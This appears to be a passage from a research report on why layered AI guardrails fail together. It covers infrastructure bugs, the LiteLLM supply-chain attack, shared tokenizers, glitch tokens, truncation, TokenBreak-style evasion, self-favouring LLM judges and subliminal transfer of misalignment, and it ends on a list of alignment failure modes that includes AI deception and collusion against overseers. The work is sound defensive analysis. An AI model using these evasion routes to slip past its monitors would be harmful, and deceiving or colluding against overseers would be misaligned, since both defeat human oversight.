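Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements throughout, but none of them captured the problem users were reporting. The company gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still get a test question right. The bugs had different symptoms on different hardware, which made the complaints look inconsistent. Anthropic also had no good way to connect complaints with recent changes to its infrastructure. When negative reports rose on 29 August, staff did not immediately link them to that day's load-balancing change.

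Privacy rules also slowed the search. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes Anthropic explaining that its internal controls limit when engineers can read users' conversations. A company that keeps its monitor's logs private for good reasons may have the same difficulty finding out why the monitor is failing.

The routing error lasted 30 days, until Anthropic corrected the routing logic on 4 September. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident report, credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs. Anthropic has since made its evaluations more sensitive and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

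#### What such bugs could do to a guardrail

Anthropic's postmortem is about the quality of Claude's answers and does not mention safety classifiers, so any effect on guardrails is an inference. The same faults may affect a guardrail more than a chatbot. A model writing a long answer can correct a bad token later, but a guardrail may answer with a single word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". If the sampler drops the most probable token, the verdict may reverse. A classifier that reads the probabilities directly would not be affected by a fault in the sampler, but it would still be affected by an error earlier in the computation.

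If two guardrails each miss 5% of attacks independently, and a fault reverses 1% of each guardrail's verdicts, each one's miss rate rises to 5.9%. If the fault affects the two guardrails independently, the joint miss rate rises from 0.25% to 0.35%. If it affects both on the same requests, the joint miss rate rises to 1.15%, more than four times the original. A company would have trouble noticing either change by testing one guardrail at a time, because a test with 500 attacks would produce about 30 misses instead of 25, a difference well within the range of chance.

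Sticky routing would make matters worse for an agent. If it keeps a session on a faulty server, the judge's errors will be concentrated in that session, and a second query to the judge will probably go to the same server.

#### Different hardware contained the damage but made it harder to find

Anthropic runs Claude on Google's TPUs, NVIDIA's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The token corruption and the compiler bug did not affect customers who used Claude through other companies' cloud platforms. The routing error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and less than 0.0004% on Google's. A company running its agent on one of these platforms and its judge on another would have been unlikely to have the same bug in both at once.

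The variety also means that every change needs testing on every platform, and the mixture of symptoms it produced delayed the diagnosis. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wonders whether the flexibility is worth the slower development and the effect on customers. It may not be for an ordinary chatbot, but the case for variety is stronger when one model checks another, because a model on another platform can still catch an error confined to the first.

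A guardrail that shares a model with the agent is exposed to faults in the agent's software only when they occur in parts that both use. In 2026, Claude Code users complained about quality for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the complaints to three unrelated changes in the product itself. The underlying model and the API, through which other programs call the model, were working normally, so a judge that called the same model through the API would presumably have kept working too.

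### A security scanner as the way in

In March 2026, attackers tampered with LiteLLM, the gateway. They got in through Trivy, an open-source tool that scans software for vulnerabilities.

According to *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the attack on Trivy began in late February. After the first disclosure on 1 March, Trivy's maintainers replaced their passwords and keys, but not all at once, and the attackers may have used a key that still worked to steal the new ones. On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a companion tool, so developers who asked for an old, trusted version received malware.

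LiteLLM used Trivy in its build pipeline, which automatically tests, scans and publishes new versions of its software. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public library of Python packages, and a second one soon afterwards. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the problem to PyPI, describes the attack in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes.

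Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, set out how they think this happened. They run LiteLLM, and they name three contributing factors:

- **A shared environment.** Every step of the pipeline ran in the same environment, so the scanner could reach credentials meant for other steps.
- **Long-lived credentials.** The keys for publishing new releases were stored in that environment and did not expire.
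- **An unpinned dependency.** The pipeline did not specify an exact version of Trivy, so it picked up the malicious one.

A code scanner doesn't need the keys used to publish the code. This one could become a route to LiteLLM's customers only because it shared an environment with those keys. LiteLLM responded by splitting testing, scanning and publishing into isolated environments and switching to credentials that expire quickly.

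The malicious code searched for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. It was in the file that runs the gateway, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The second version also added a type of file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the code could run even in programs that never used LiteLLM. If a company had installed that version on a machine where it also ran a classifier, the malware would have started along with the classifier.

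LiteLLM describes credential theft and reports no tampering with guardrails. But malicious code is especially dangerous in a gateway, because the gateway often holds the keys for both the agent and the judge, and many guardrails run only when the gateway calls them. An attacker who controls the gateway could skip that call or replace the guardrail's answer.

Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the gateway with everything it needs, were not affected because the image specifies exact versions of its components. People were at risk if they installed LiteLLM during those hours without choosing a version, or if other software did so for them. The source code on GitHub was clean throughout, so reviewing it alone would not have revealed the problem.

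The campaign went well beyond LiteLLM. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), a July notice coordinated with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, attributes the campaign to a criminal group that also altered a software kit from the telecoms company Telnyx and another security scanner, KICS. The FBI warns that criminals may use the stolen credentials long after the original attack. The security vendor CloudSEK estimates in *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026) that the campaign potentially exposed more than 2,500 organizations and about 434,000 build pipelines, but stresses that the malicious code did not necessarily run in all of them.

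#### Comparison with Log4Shell and the XZ backdoor

The FBI recommends using exact, verified versions of tools and waiting before installing a new release, for example for seven days. That wait is about 250 times as long as the malicious LiteLLM packages were available, so it would have kept them out. Two earlier incidents show that such rules have limits.

Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a library that many Java programs use to write logs. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a certain kind of text. This is a problem for a monitor, which has to record hostile text to do its job. The flaw was an honest mistake that had been in the library since 2013, so waiting a week before updating or sticking to a trusted old version would not have helped. Operators needed to update as fast as they could.

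In early 2024, a contributor to XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, hid a backdoor in two releases after spending more than two years earning the maintainer's trust. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it about five weeks after the first of these releases, while investigating why logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. Waiting seven days before installing new releases would have been too short a delay to catch it. Checking the releases' signatures would not have raised suspicion either, because the contributor was authorized to make releases.

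A fixed rule for updates therefore can't cover all three cases. The coding-agent company could delay routine updates and make exceptions for urgent security fixes, but it would still be vulnerable to a patient insider. Such an attack would do less damage if the compromised component could not reach the other layers' credentials.

### Shared cryptography

After the attack, LiteLLM began to sign its Docker images so that customers could verify where the images came from. Signatures depend on cryptography, as do most connections between the parts of an AI service. In the coding-agent service, the agent's software uses a certificate to verify that it is connected to the real judge, and the log store uses a signed token to identify the program requesting access. Engines from different vendors typically use the same few public algorithms for these checks.

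On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies said the weaknesses do not immediately threaten the public or affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST designed those standards to withstand quantum computers, and they rest on different mathematics.

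Programmers can avoid the ShadowMQ flaw by writing better code, but every correct implementation of a mathematically weak algorithm has the same weakness. The coding-agent company could use different engines, chips and vendors for its agent and its judge and still rely on one broken algorithm for both. In the worst case, an attacker could use the same method to impersonate the judge, forge a guardrail update and gain access to the logs. No public evidence shows that the new findings make any of this possible. Since the algorithms are secret, an outside company can't check which of its layers they concern.

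US agencies had given a similar warning three days earlier. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes them as saying that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency nonetheless urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to post-quantum algorithms faster. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own move several years from now, but now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier.

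The new algorithms will also be a shared dependency. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, back the same NIST standards. Sharing standards makes sense because programs need a common method to communicate, and people come to trust an algorithm after many attempts to break it have failed. A private algorithm for each safety layer would probably be much weaker. Designers can instead combine an old and a new algorithm in one connection, as some web browsers and servers already do, so that an attacker has to break both.

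Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness depends on agility rather than faith in any one algorithm. To be agile, the coding-agent company would need to list where each layer uses cryptography and be able to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the layer. It would also need a way to deliver the replacement that doesn't rely solely on the signatures being replaced.

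## Should a guardrail read text through the same tokenizer as the model?

A guardrail that is a language model needs a tokenizer to cut text into numbered units, and its developer can use the guarded model's tokenizer or a different one. A shared tokenizer exposes both models to the same defects, but with different tokenizers the guardrail may check a different text from the one the guarded model acts on.

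### From a sentence to a list of numbers

Take the sentence "The café's dogs sleep." and a small invented vocabulary. A typical tokenizer works in four steps:

| Step | What the tokenizer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Converts characters that computers can store in several ways to one form. The "é" may arrive as one character or as an "e" plus a separate accent. | The café's dogs sleep. |
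| Splitting | Cuts the text at spaces, punctuation and contractions | The / café / 's / dogs / sleep / . |
| Merging | Starts from single letters and joins neighbours according to a learned list of rules | The / ca / fé / 's / dog / s / sleep / . |
| Numbering | Looks up each unit's number in the vocabulary | 51, 208, 977, 14, 412, 8, 1630, 5 |

The model then looks up a vector, a list of values it learned in training, for each number.

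The merging rules come from sample text. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring units until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, so common words become single tokens and rare ones stay in pieces. Tokenizers differ at every step. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares fourteen of them, with vocabularies from 259 entries to more than 256,000. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer always splits "we'll" in two, while the BLOOM model's can keep it whole.

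For a conversation, a chat template also arranges the messages in a fixed format and adds special tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and where the model's answer ends. In the coding-agent service, these markers separate the company's instructions from the customer's request. Small differences between templates matter too. In Mistral AI's *Tokenization*, the templates for the first two tokenizer versions differ only in their spaces.

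Some tokenizers also accept special tokens that a user has typed as ordinary text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) advises developers to handle these with care. If the agent's software turns such text into a real marker of who is speaking and the guardrail's software doesn't, the two models will attribute the same text to different speakers. Even genuine markers may not be enough for a model to tell privileged text from untrusted input. Willison calls the 2026 findings by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell on how models make this distinction bad news.

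### Defects that a shared tokenizer passes on

#### Tokens the model hardly saw in training

Developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model, using a smaller set of text. Its vocabulary can therefore include tokens that rarely or never appeared in the model's training data. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. The model has no useful vector for such an under-trained token and may process it incorrectly or produce nonsense.

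Land and Bartolo search for these tokens by examining the models' token vectors, since the vector of an unseen token tends to stay near zero or near its starting value. They then prompt the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% and count a token as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1%. Every model they tested had some, typically 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. The problem persists in newer models. HiddenLayer's *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs* reports it in the Qwen3 tokenizer.

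Two models with the same tokenizer often fail on the same tokens. Li et al. (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, looked for tokens that make a model fail at simple tasks such as repeating or spelling a string. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which share a tokenizer, had 1,827 of these tokens in common, an overlap of 65%. If the failures had been spread randomly across the tokenizer's roughly 100,000 entries, the two models would have shared fewer than a hundred.

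The tokenizer is only part of the cause, because two models from one company probably also have similar training data. Sharing a tokenizer also doesn't guarantee a high overlap, which was only 34% for two sizes of Llama 2. Land and Bartolo confirmed 67 under-trained tokens in the largest GPT-2 model and 200 in GPT-J, a separate model that reuses GPT-2's tokenizer. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. Land and Bartolo suggest that GPT-J's training data had less in common with the text used to build the tokenizer than GPT-2's did.

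A guardrail bought from another vendor may still share the model's tokenizer weaknesses. Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama 3 and Stability AI's StableLM2 all use modified or extended versions of the tokenizer that OpenAI built for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Land and Bartolo found many of the same under-trained tokens across these families.

#### Mishandled scripts

Computers store an English letter as one byte and most characters of other scripts as several. Many tokenizers merge bytes instead of whole characters, so a token can end partway through a character. The tokenizer for Llama 3.1 has 1,224 of these incomplete tokens. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (2024) tested unusual pairs of them on several models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral-Nemo, and found that they led to false outputs much more often than pairs of complete tokens,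 even when both tokens appeared often in training.

The same phrases rarely caused trouble when the researchers split them into different tokens. This is good evidence for giving the guardrail a different tokenizer from the model's, because only the tokenization changed.

Other weaknesses are common to all tokenizers. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models with the same architecture, data sources and starting values but different tokenizers. They tested the models on about 5,000 questions in five languages, many with realistic variations such as typing errors or missing accents. Some tokenizers worked much better than others, but unusual Unicode formatting and technical notation caused problems for all of them. These inputs are like Eckhardt and Lee's hard cases, on which separately built guardrails fail together. The models were small and answered general-knowledge questions, so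 the results may not carry over to guardrails.

#### Bugs in the software

Tokenizer software is a small source of known bugs. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs from five engines and traced 12 to incorrect tokenization. Another five came from mishandling input characters or converting tokens back into text incorrectly. Together these are less than 2% of the total, but the study could count only bugs that somebody had noticed and reported. A wrongly split word may go unnoticed because the model still gives a plausible answer.

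One library often serves many models, so they can share its bugs. A comment in vLLM's code describes a workaround for an end-of-text marker that Hugging Face's transformers library added by mistake. A flaw can also stop a layer altogether. OSV's *CVE-2026-85670* (2026) describes one in Hugging Face's tokenizers library that crashes a program when it loads a specially crafted tokenizer file. An attacker who could put that file in a shared store could take down the agent and its guardrails at their next restart. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1260* describes a flaw in Google's SentencePiece library that might let a crafted model file run an attacker's code. Both attacks require the operator to load an untrusted file, so checking where tokenizer files come from would prevent most of the danger.

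### When the guardrail reads a different text

Web security has long dealt with programs that read the same message differently. A web request can state its length in two ways, and if it uses both, a filter may go by one while the server behind it goes by the other. The server may then treat the last part of the message as a new request that the filter never checked. Security researchers described this attack, called request smuggling, in 2005. Web standards now specify which length takes precedence and advise treating such messages as errors.

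A guardrail and an agent can also read the same text differently. Altıntaş and colleagues note that the tokenizer for T5, an older Google model, has no token for curly braces. A guardrail built on T5 would lose the braces from a customer's program, while the coding agent would read them normally.

*TokenBreak* (2025) shows that attackers can exploit the way a guardrail splits text into tokens. The researchers tested nine text classifiers on 1,000 samples each, altered so that some classifiers misjudged them but the intended recipient, whether a model or a person, could still understand them. Some tokenizer families left classifiers more exposed than others. A model's tokenizer usually comes with its architecture, so a developer can predict the exposure from the type of model. The paper also mentions a separate weakness in guardrails that use one of the alternative tokenizers, so choosing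 a less exposed family reduces this risk but may introduce another.

*TokenBreak* doesn't show that the guardrails would have done better with the guarded model's tokenizer. A shared tokenizer would give both models the same unusual pieces, but a large model might still recover the meaning when a small classifier could not. The comparison with web requests fails here because a standard can define where a request ends but not how a model will interpret a sentence.

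#### Tokenizers that match only in name

A company may think two layers share a tokenizer when their software splits text differently. Mistral AI's *Fixing Mistral-Common vs Hugging Face Tokenizer Mismatch* describes a model whose Hugging Face tokenizer had a wrong splitting rule. Mistral's software split the word "The" in single quotation marks into three tokens, while the Hugging Face version split it into four. Mistral found discrepancies in less than 1% of tokens. Developers who used the faulty tokenizer when training new models from this one trained them on incorrectly split text.

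The gap can be larger for particular texts. A bug report for another Mistral model, *use_fast=False tokenizer broken*, gives a string that one version of the tokenizer splits into 4 tokens and another into 11, because one version still used an old splitting rule. If the coding-agent company trained its guardrail with one version and ran its agent on the other, the two could split text differently and still share the defects of a common vocabulary.

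#### A guardrail that sees only part of the input

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* is a small classifier that detects attacks on language models. It can process at most 512 tokens at a time, while a coding agent may open files many times longer. If the software cut off everything past that limit, the agent would act on text that the guardrail had not scanned. Meta therefore advises splitting long inputs into segments and scanning them in parallel.

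Splitting a file into segments makes false alarms more likely. A file of 10,000 tokens makes 20 segments. If the guardrail wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless segments, independently of one another, it will flag about 10% of harmless files of that length. Splitting may also hide an instruction that runs across a boundary, because each half can look harmless. Overlapping the segments reduces this problem but creates more segments to scan.

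Equal token limits don't guarantee equal coverage either, because average token length differs between tokenizers. In the training data that Altıntaş and colleagues used, a token averaged about 4.7 bytes with the tokenizer for Google's Gemma 2 and one byte with the tokenizer for ByT5, a model that reads bytes directly. A limit of 512 tokens therefore covers about 2,400 bytes of such text with Gemma 2's tokenizer and 512 bytes with ByT5's.

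#### Checking an answer while the model writes it

A shared tokenizer is useful when a guardrail must stop an answer partway through. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guardrail, built on the Qwen3 model, that classifies each token as the guarded model produces it. A guardrail with a different tokenizer has to turn the tokens back into text and retokenize it, and the newest token may end in the middle of a word or character.

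Developers can work around differences between tokenizers. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains guardrails to predict from the start of an answer whether the rest will be harmful. Where tokenizers differ, it attaches training labels to stretches of decoded text instead of to token positions, which lets the method transfer to models from the Gemma and Qwen families.

### Which risk is easier to control?

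The evidence doesn't settle whether a guardrail is safer with the guarded model's tokenizer or a different one. No published experiment appears to have tested one guardrail with each tokenizer and counted the attacks that got past both the guardrail and the model. Comparing existing products would not isolate the tokenizer's effect, because a guardrail that shares the model's tokenizer is often built on the same base model too, and may share blind spots through its weights. Turning the fourteen *TokSuite* models into guardrails would be one way to isolate it.

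Until someone does this, the stronger argument is for a different tokenizer, because software can detect many mismatches by comparing what each layer received, whereas two models can misread the same token without anything looking wrong in the text or the logs. The company could still use the agent's tokenizer in its output classifier, to check answers as they appear, and a different one in its input classifier.

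The company could **normalize each request and file once**, then send the result to the classifiers, the agent and the judge. Normalizing only the guardrail's copy would create a new mismatch between what the guardrail and the agent read. Strong normalization can damage code, for example by turning "x²" into "x2", so a coding agent needs a milder form that only merges different encodings of the same character. Many disguises survive this milder form. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) recommends normalization only in combination with other defences, such as classifiers based on meaning and controls on actions. The classifiers, agent and judge would also share a new dependency, the normalizer.

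*Tokenization Gotchas* advises developers to turn the tokens back into text just before the model runs. Its example is a line break that was present in training but missing in deployment. The coding-agent company could compare the decoded text with what the guardrail approved to find missing text, cut-off files and unexpected markers. This would not reveal the Mistral fault, because both sets of tokens decode to the same word. To catch that fault, the company would have to compare the token IDs from both versions. Under-trained tokens also decode correctly, so finding them requires tests like Land and Bartolo's.

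The way a tokenizer splits text can help reveal disguised prompts. *Broken-Token* (2025) flags text with few characters per token, because tokenizers break unfamiliar strings into short pieces. For all four tokenizers tested, the average differed clearly between ordinary prompts and encoded versions of them. These averages don't show how many harmless files the method would flag, and program code contains many strings that look like encoded text.

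**Adding a check that uses no tokenizer helps.** Fixed rules can search the characters directly, but they find only what their writers anticipated. A model that reads bytes has no learned vocabulary, so it has no merging rules that could go wrong. ByT5's byte-level scheme was among the most robust that Altıntaş and colleagues tested, but it needs several times as many steps to read the same text as a model with a learned vocabulary. The sandbox's limits don't depend on reading text, so they hold however the tokenizers split a command.

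## Does a guardrail built from the same base model share its blind spots?

A language-model guardrail is often built from a base model related to the model it guards, in which case the two probably share some blind spots. But models from unrelated companies also make many of the same mistakes, so choosing a different base model removes only part of the overlap.

### How developers make a guardrail from a base model

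The quickest way to make a guardrail is to prompt an existing model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this on requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers added each request to a fixed prompt and read a verdict from the reply. One of the models used as judges was Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same model the requests were meant for.

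Developers can also fine-tune a base model by training it further on labelled examples. Anthropic fine-tuned its smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 into a classifier to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026).

A guardrail may inherit four things from earlier models:

- **Weights.** Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and usually changes them only a little. If the base model never learned that a certain command is dangerous, and the labelled examples don't include it, the guardrail won't recognize it either.
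- **Training data.** Different companies collect much of the same public text, so their models may have the same gaps.
- **Labels written by another model.** *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes that learned from the verdicts of an LLM judge. If a judge calls an attack harmless, the guardrail learns to pass it, and a test that uses the same judge's labels counts the miss as a correct answer.
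- **The training recipe.** Many companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. A weakness of this method can appear in both the agent and its judge.

### Models from different companies make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

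| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer if models guessed at random | Same wrong answer observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |

The clearest case of a shared base is a pair of Llama models from Meta. One handles images as well as text and probably derives from the other's family of text models. When both were wrong, they agreed 97% of the time. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects those two models.

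Kim and colleagues also used regression to separate the effects of sharing a company and sharing an architecture. On the HuggingFace data, two models of average accuracy with different companies and architectures picked the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. A shared company added about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture about 8. By this estimate, a pair that shares both agrees about 41 points more often than random guessing would, and changing both would remove only about a third of that excess.

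More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. On Helm, the regression implies that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both miss, compared with 60% for an average pair. Hard cases like Eckhardt and Lee's may explain part of this. As models improve, they stop missing the easy questions, and the ones they still miss may have one especially tempting wrong answer or an error in the answer key.

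#### Judges favour models like themselves

A model that judges another model's answers may approve mistakes that it makes too. Kim and colleagues used some models' answers as the key for marking the others. Each of these judges overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had given the same answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the same problem with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Their measure, CAPA, therefore compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

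κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 means complete agreement. For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would give the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

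Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. A judge's scores rose with its similarity to the model it was marking, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because more accurate models deserve higher scores and also resemble good judges. Controlling for accuracy lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family gave a small Qwen model 71% and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

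They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If a company upgrades both its agent and its judge, each may make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may be common to both.

#### Forecasts from three companies

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The questions came from the forecasting website Metaculus. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. The errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini.

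Because the models might have seen some of the outcomes in training, Spiro repeated the analysis without the 27% of questions on which all three were correct and extremely confident. The average correlation hardly changed, from 0.77 to 0.78.

Spiro contrasts these figures with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, taken from earlier research. But part of the models' correlation arises because the study calculates errors by subtracting each question's outcome from every model's forecast. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question, for unrelated reasons, would have a correlation of exactly 1. The contrast with humans is therefore informative only if the earlier research measured errors the same way and on similar questions.

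All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared tendency. Spiro suggests that overlapping training text, similar use of human feedback and the common transformer design could have caused this, but we can't tell from the study which of them are responsible.

#### From wrong answers to missed attacks

None of these numbers is the φ of two guardrails. Kim and colleagues' measure would not work for guardrails, because a guardrail usually has only two verdicts. When two guardrails both miss an attack, both have called it harmless, so they would agree on 100% of their joint misses even if their errors were independent.

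The models in these studies were also answering exam questions or predicting events rather than doing a guardrail's job, and nobody had designed the questions to fool a particular model, as attackers do. Fine-tuning a guardrail on attacks could make its mistakes either more or less like those of other models built from the same base. Many of the models studied are also several generations old. Yang's tests of LLM judges are closer to the guardrail case.

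The studies show that a different vendor's name is poor evidence of independence. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organization Gradient Institute, recommends treating unanimous agreement between AI systems in new or ambiguous situations as a possible warning sign. In the coding-agent service, staff could review a sample of the unusual commands that every guardrail approved, as well as those on which the guardrails disagreed.

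### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models with a common base can also pass on traits through training data that seems unrelated to them, which researchers call subliminal learning. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, using a "teacher" model that produces training data and a "student" model that learns from it.

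The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano with a prompt that made it favour owls. The researchers used it to generate number sequences and discarded any that contained anything other than numbers and punctuation. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model answered "owl" 12% of the time, and the fine-tuned copy did so more than 60% of the time. Fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt had no such effect.

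In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the teacher, a GPT-4.1 model, on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to ordinary questions. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the number sequences it generated. A student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the controls. When the teacher instead wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers removed wrong or suspicious ones, the student gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

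#### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues prove that a student with the same starting weights as its teacher will tend to move in the teacher's direction, whatever data it learns from. The idea is easiest to see when the student minimizes the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let Δ_T be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how each output changes with each weight. The change in the teacher's outputs is then about JΔ_T. One small training step moves the student's weights by

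Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η|JΔ_T|²

which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and except in rare cases it moves towards it. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the overlap can have either sign. This fits the experiments, in which GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were the only pair of different models that reliably passed on preferences to each other. Those two reportedly started from the same weights.

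A company could spread a fault this way if it trained its guardrail on text that its agent had written, and filtering the text might not prevent it. When Cloud and colleagues put the same data in a model's prompt instead of training the model on it, the trait didn't appear, which suggests that a model asked to inspect the data would not notice anything.

#### How strong and how common is it?

Later experiments found that a shared base makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary for it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small open models whose training histories differ in known ways. It counted how many students of biased teachers were more likely than every control student to name their teacher's animal.

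| What the teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| The order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The same pattern appears in larger models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on a million number sequences from a Qwen model prompted to love cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings, and the Llama student in only a few percent. *Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that skills can also pass this way. After training on answers to unrelated questions, a student with the teacher's base model improved its letter-counting accuracy from about 27% to 60%. A student with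 a different base model scored 9.5%, about the same as its control, even though it could learn the task when trained on it directly.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A trait corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activations, and part of that direction is specific to the model. Imitating the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in that direction, but the same shift has little effect in a model that arranges its activations differently.

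The effect can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on to the weights, and not when they trained all the weights. Changing the prompt could also remove it. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt from training, but in 13% without a system prompt, not far above the original 9%. Tang and colleagues did get a transfer when they trained all the weights, though in a much smaller model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

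These findings give a company a reason to avoid training a guardrail on its agent's outputs if the two share a base model, but they don't show how often a guardrail would inherit a blind spot. Most of the experiments concern simple preferences, which Cloud and colleagues acknowledge is a limitation, according to Nature Asia. None tested whether a guardrail learned to overlook an attack.

### Do alignment techniques fail together?

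The agent and its judge may also have the same weaknesses because developers trained them with the same techniques. Of the seven alignment techniques Dung and Mai compared, three fit easily into how companies train models now: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a version in which an AI gives the feedback (RLAIF), and weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor.

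The others are less common. In debate, two models argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the internal activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty. "Scientist AI" is a proposed system that gives explanations and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among AI assistants, and a new model learns from the combined result.

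The table shows whether they judge each technique to be prone to seven kinds of failure. "Cost" means the technique is so expensive that developers may not use it. "Capability" means it stops working if models become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps. "Deception" means a model only pretends to have the right aims, and "collusion" means several AI systems cooperate against their overseers. "Narrow training" means training a model on one bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes its behaviour worse in general. "Checking" means judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. "New situations" means good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to use.

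| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Narrow training | Checking | New situations |
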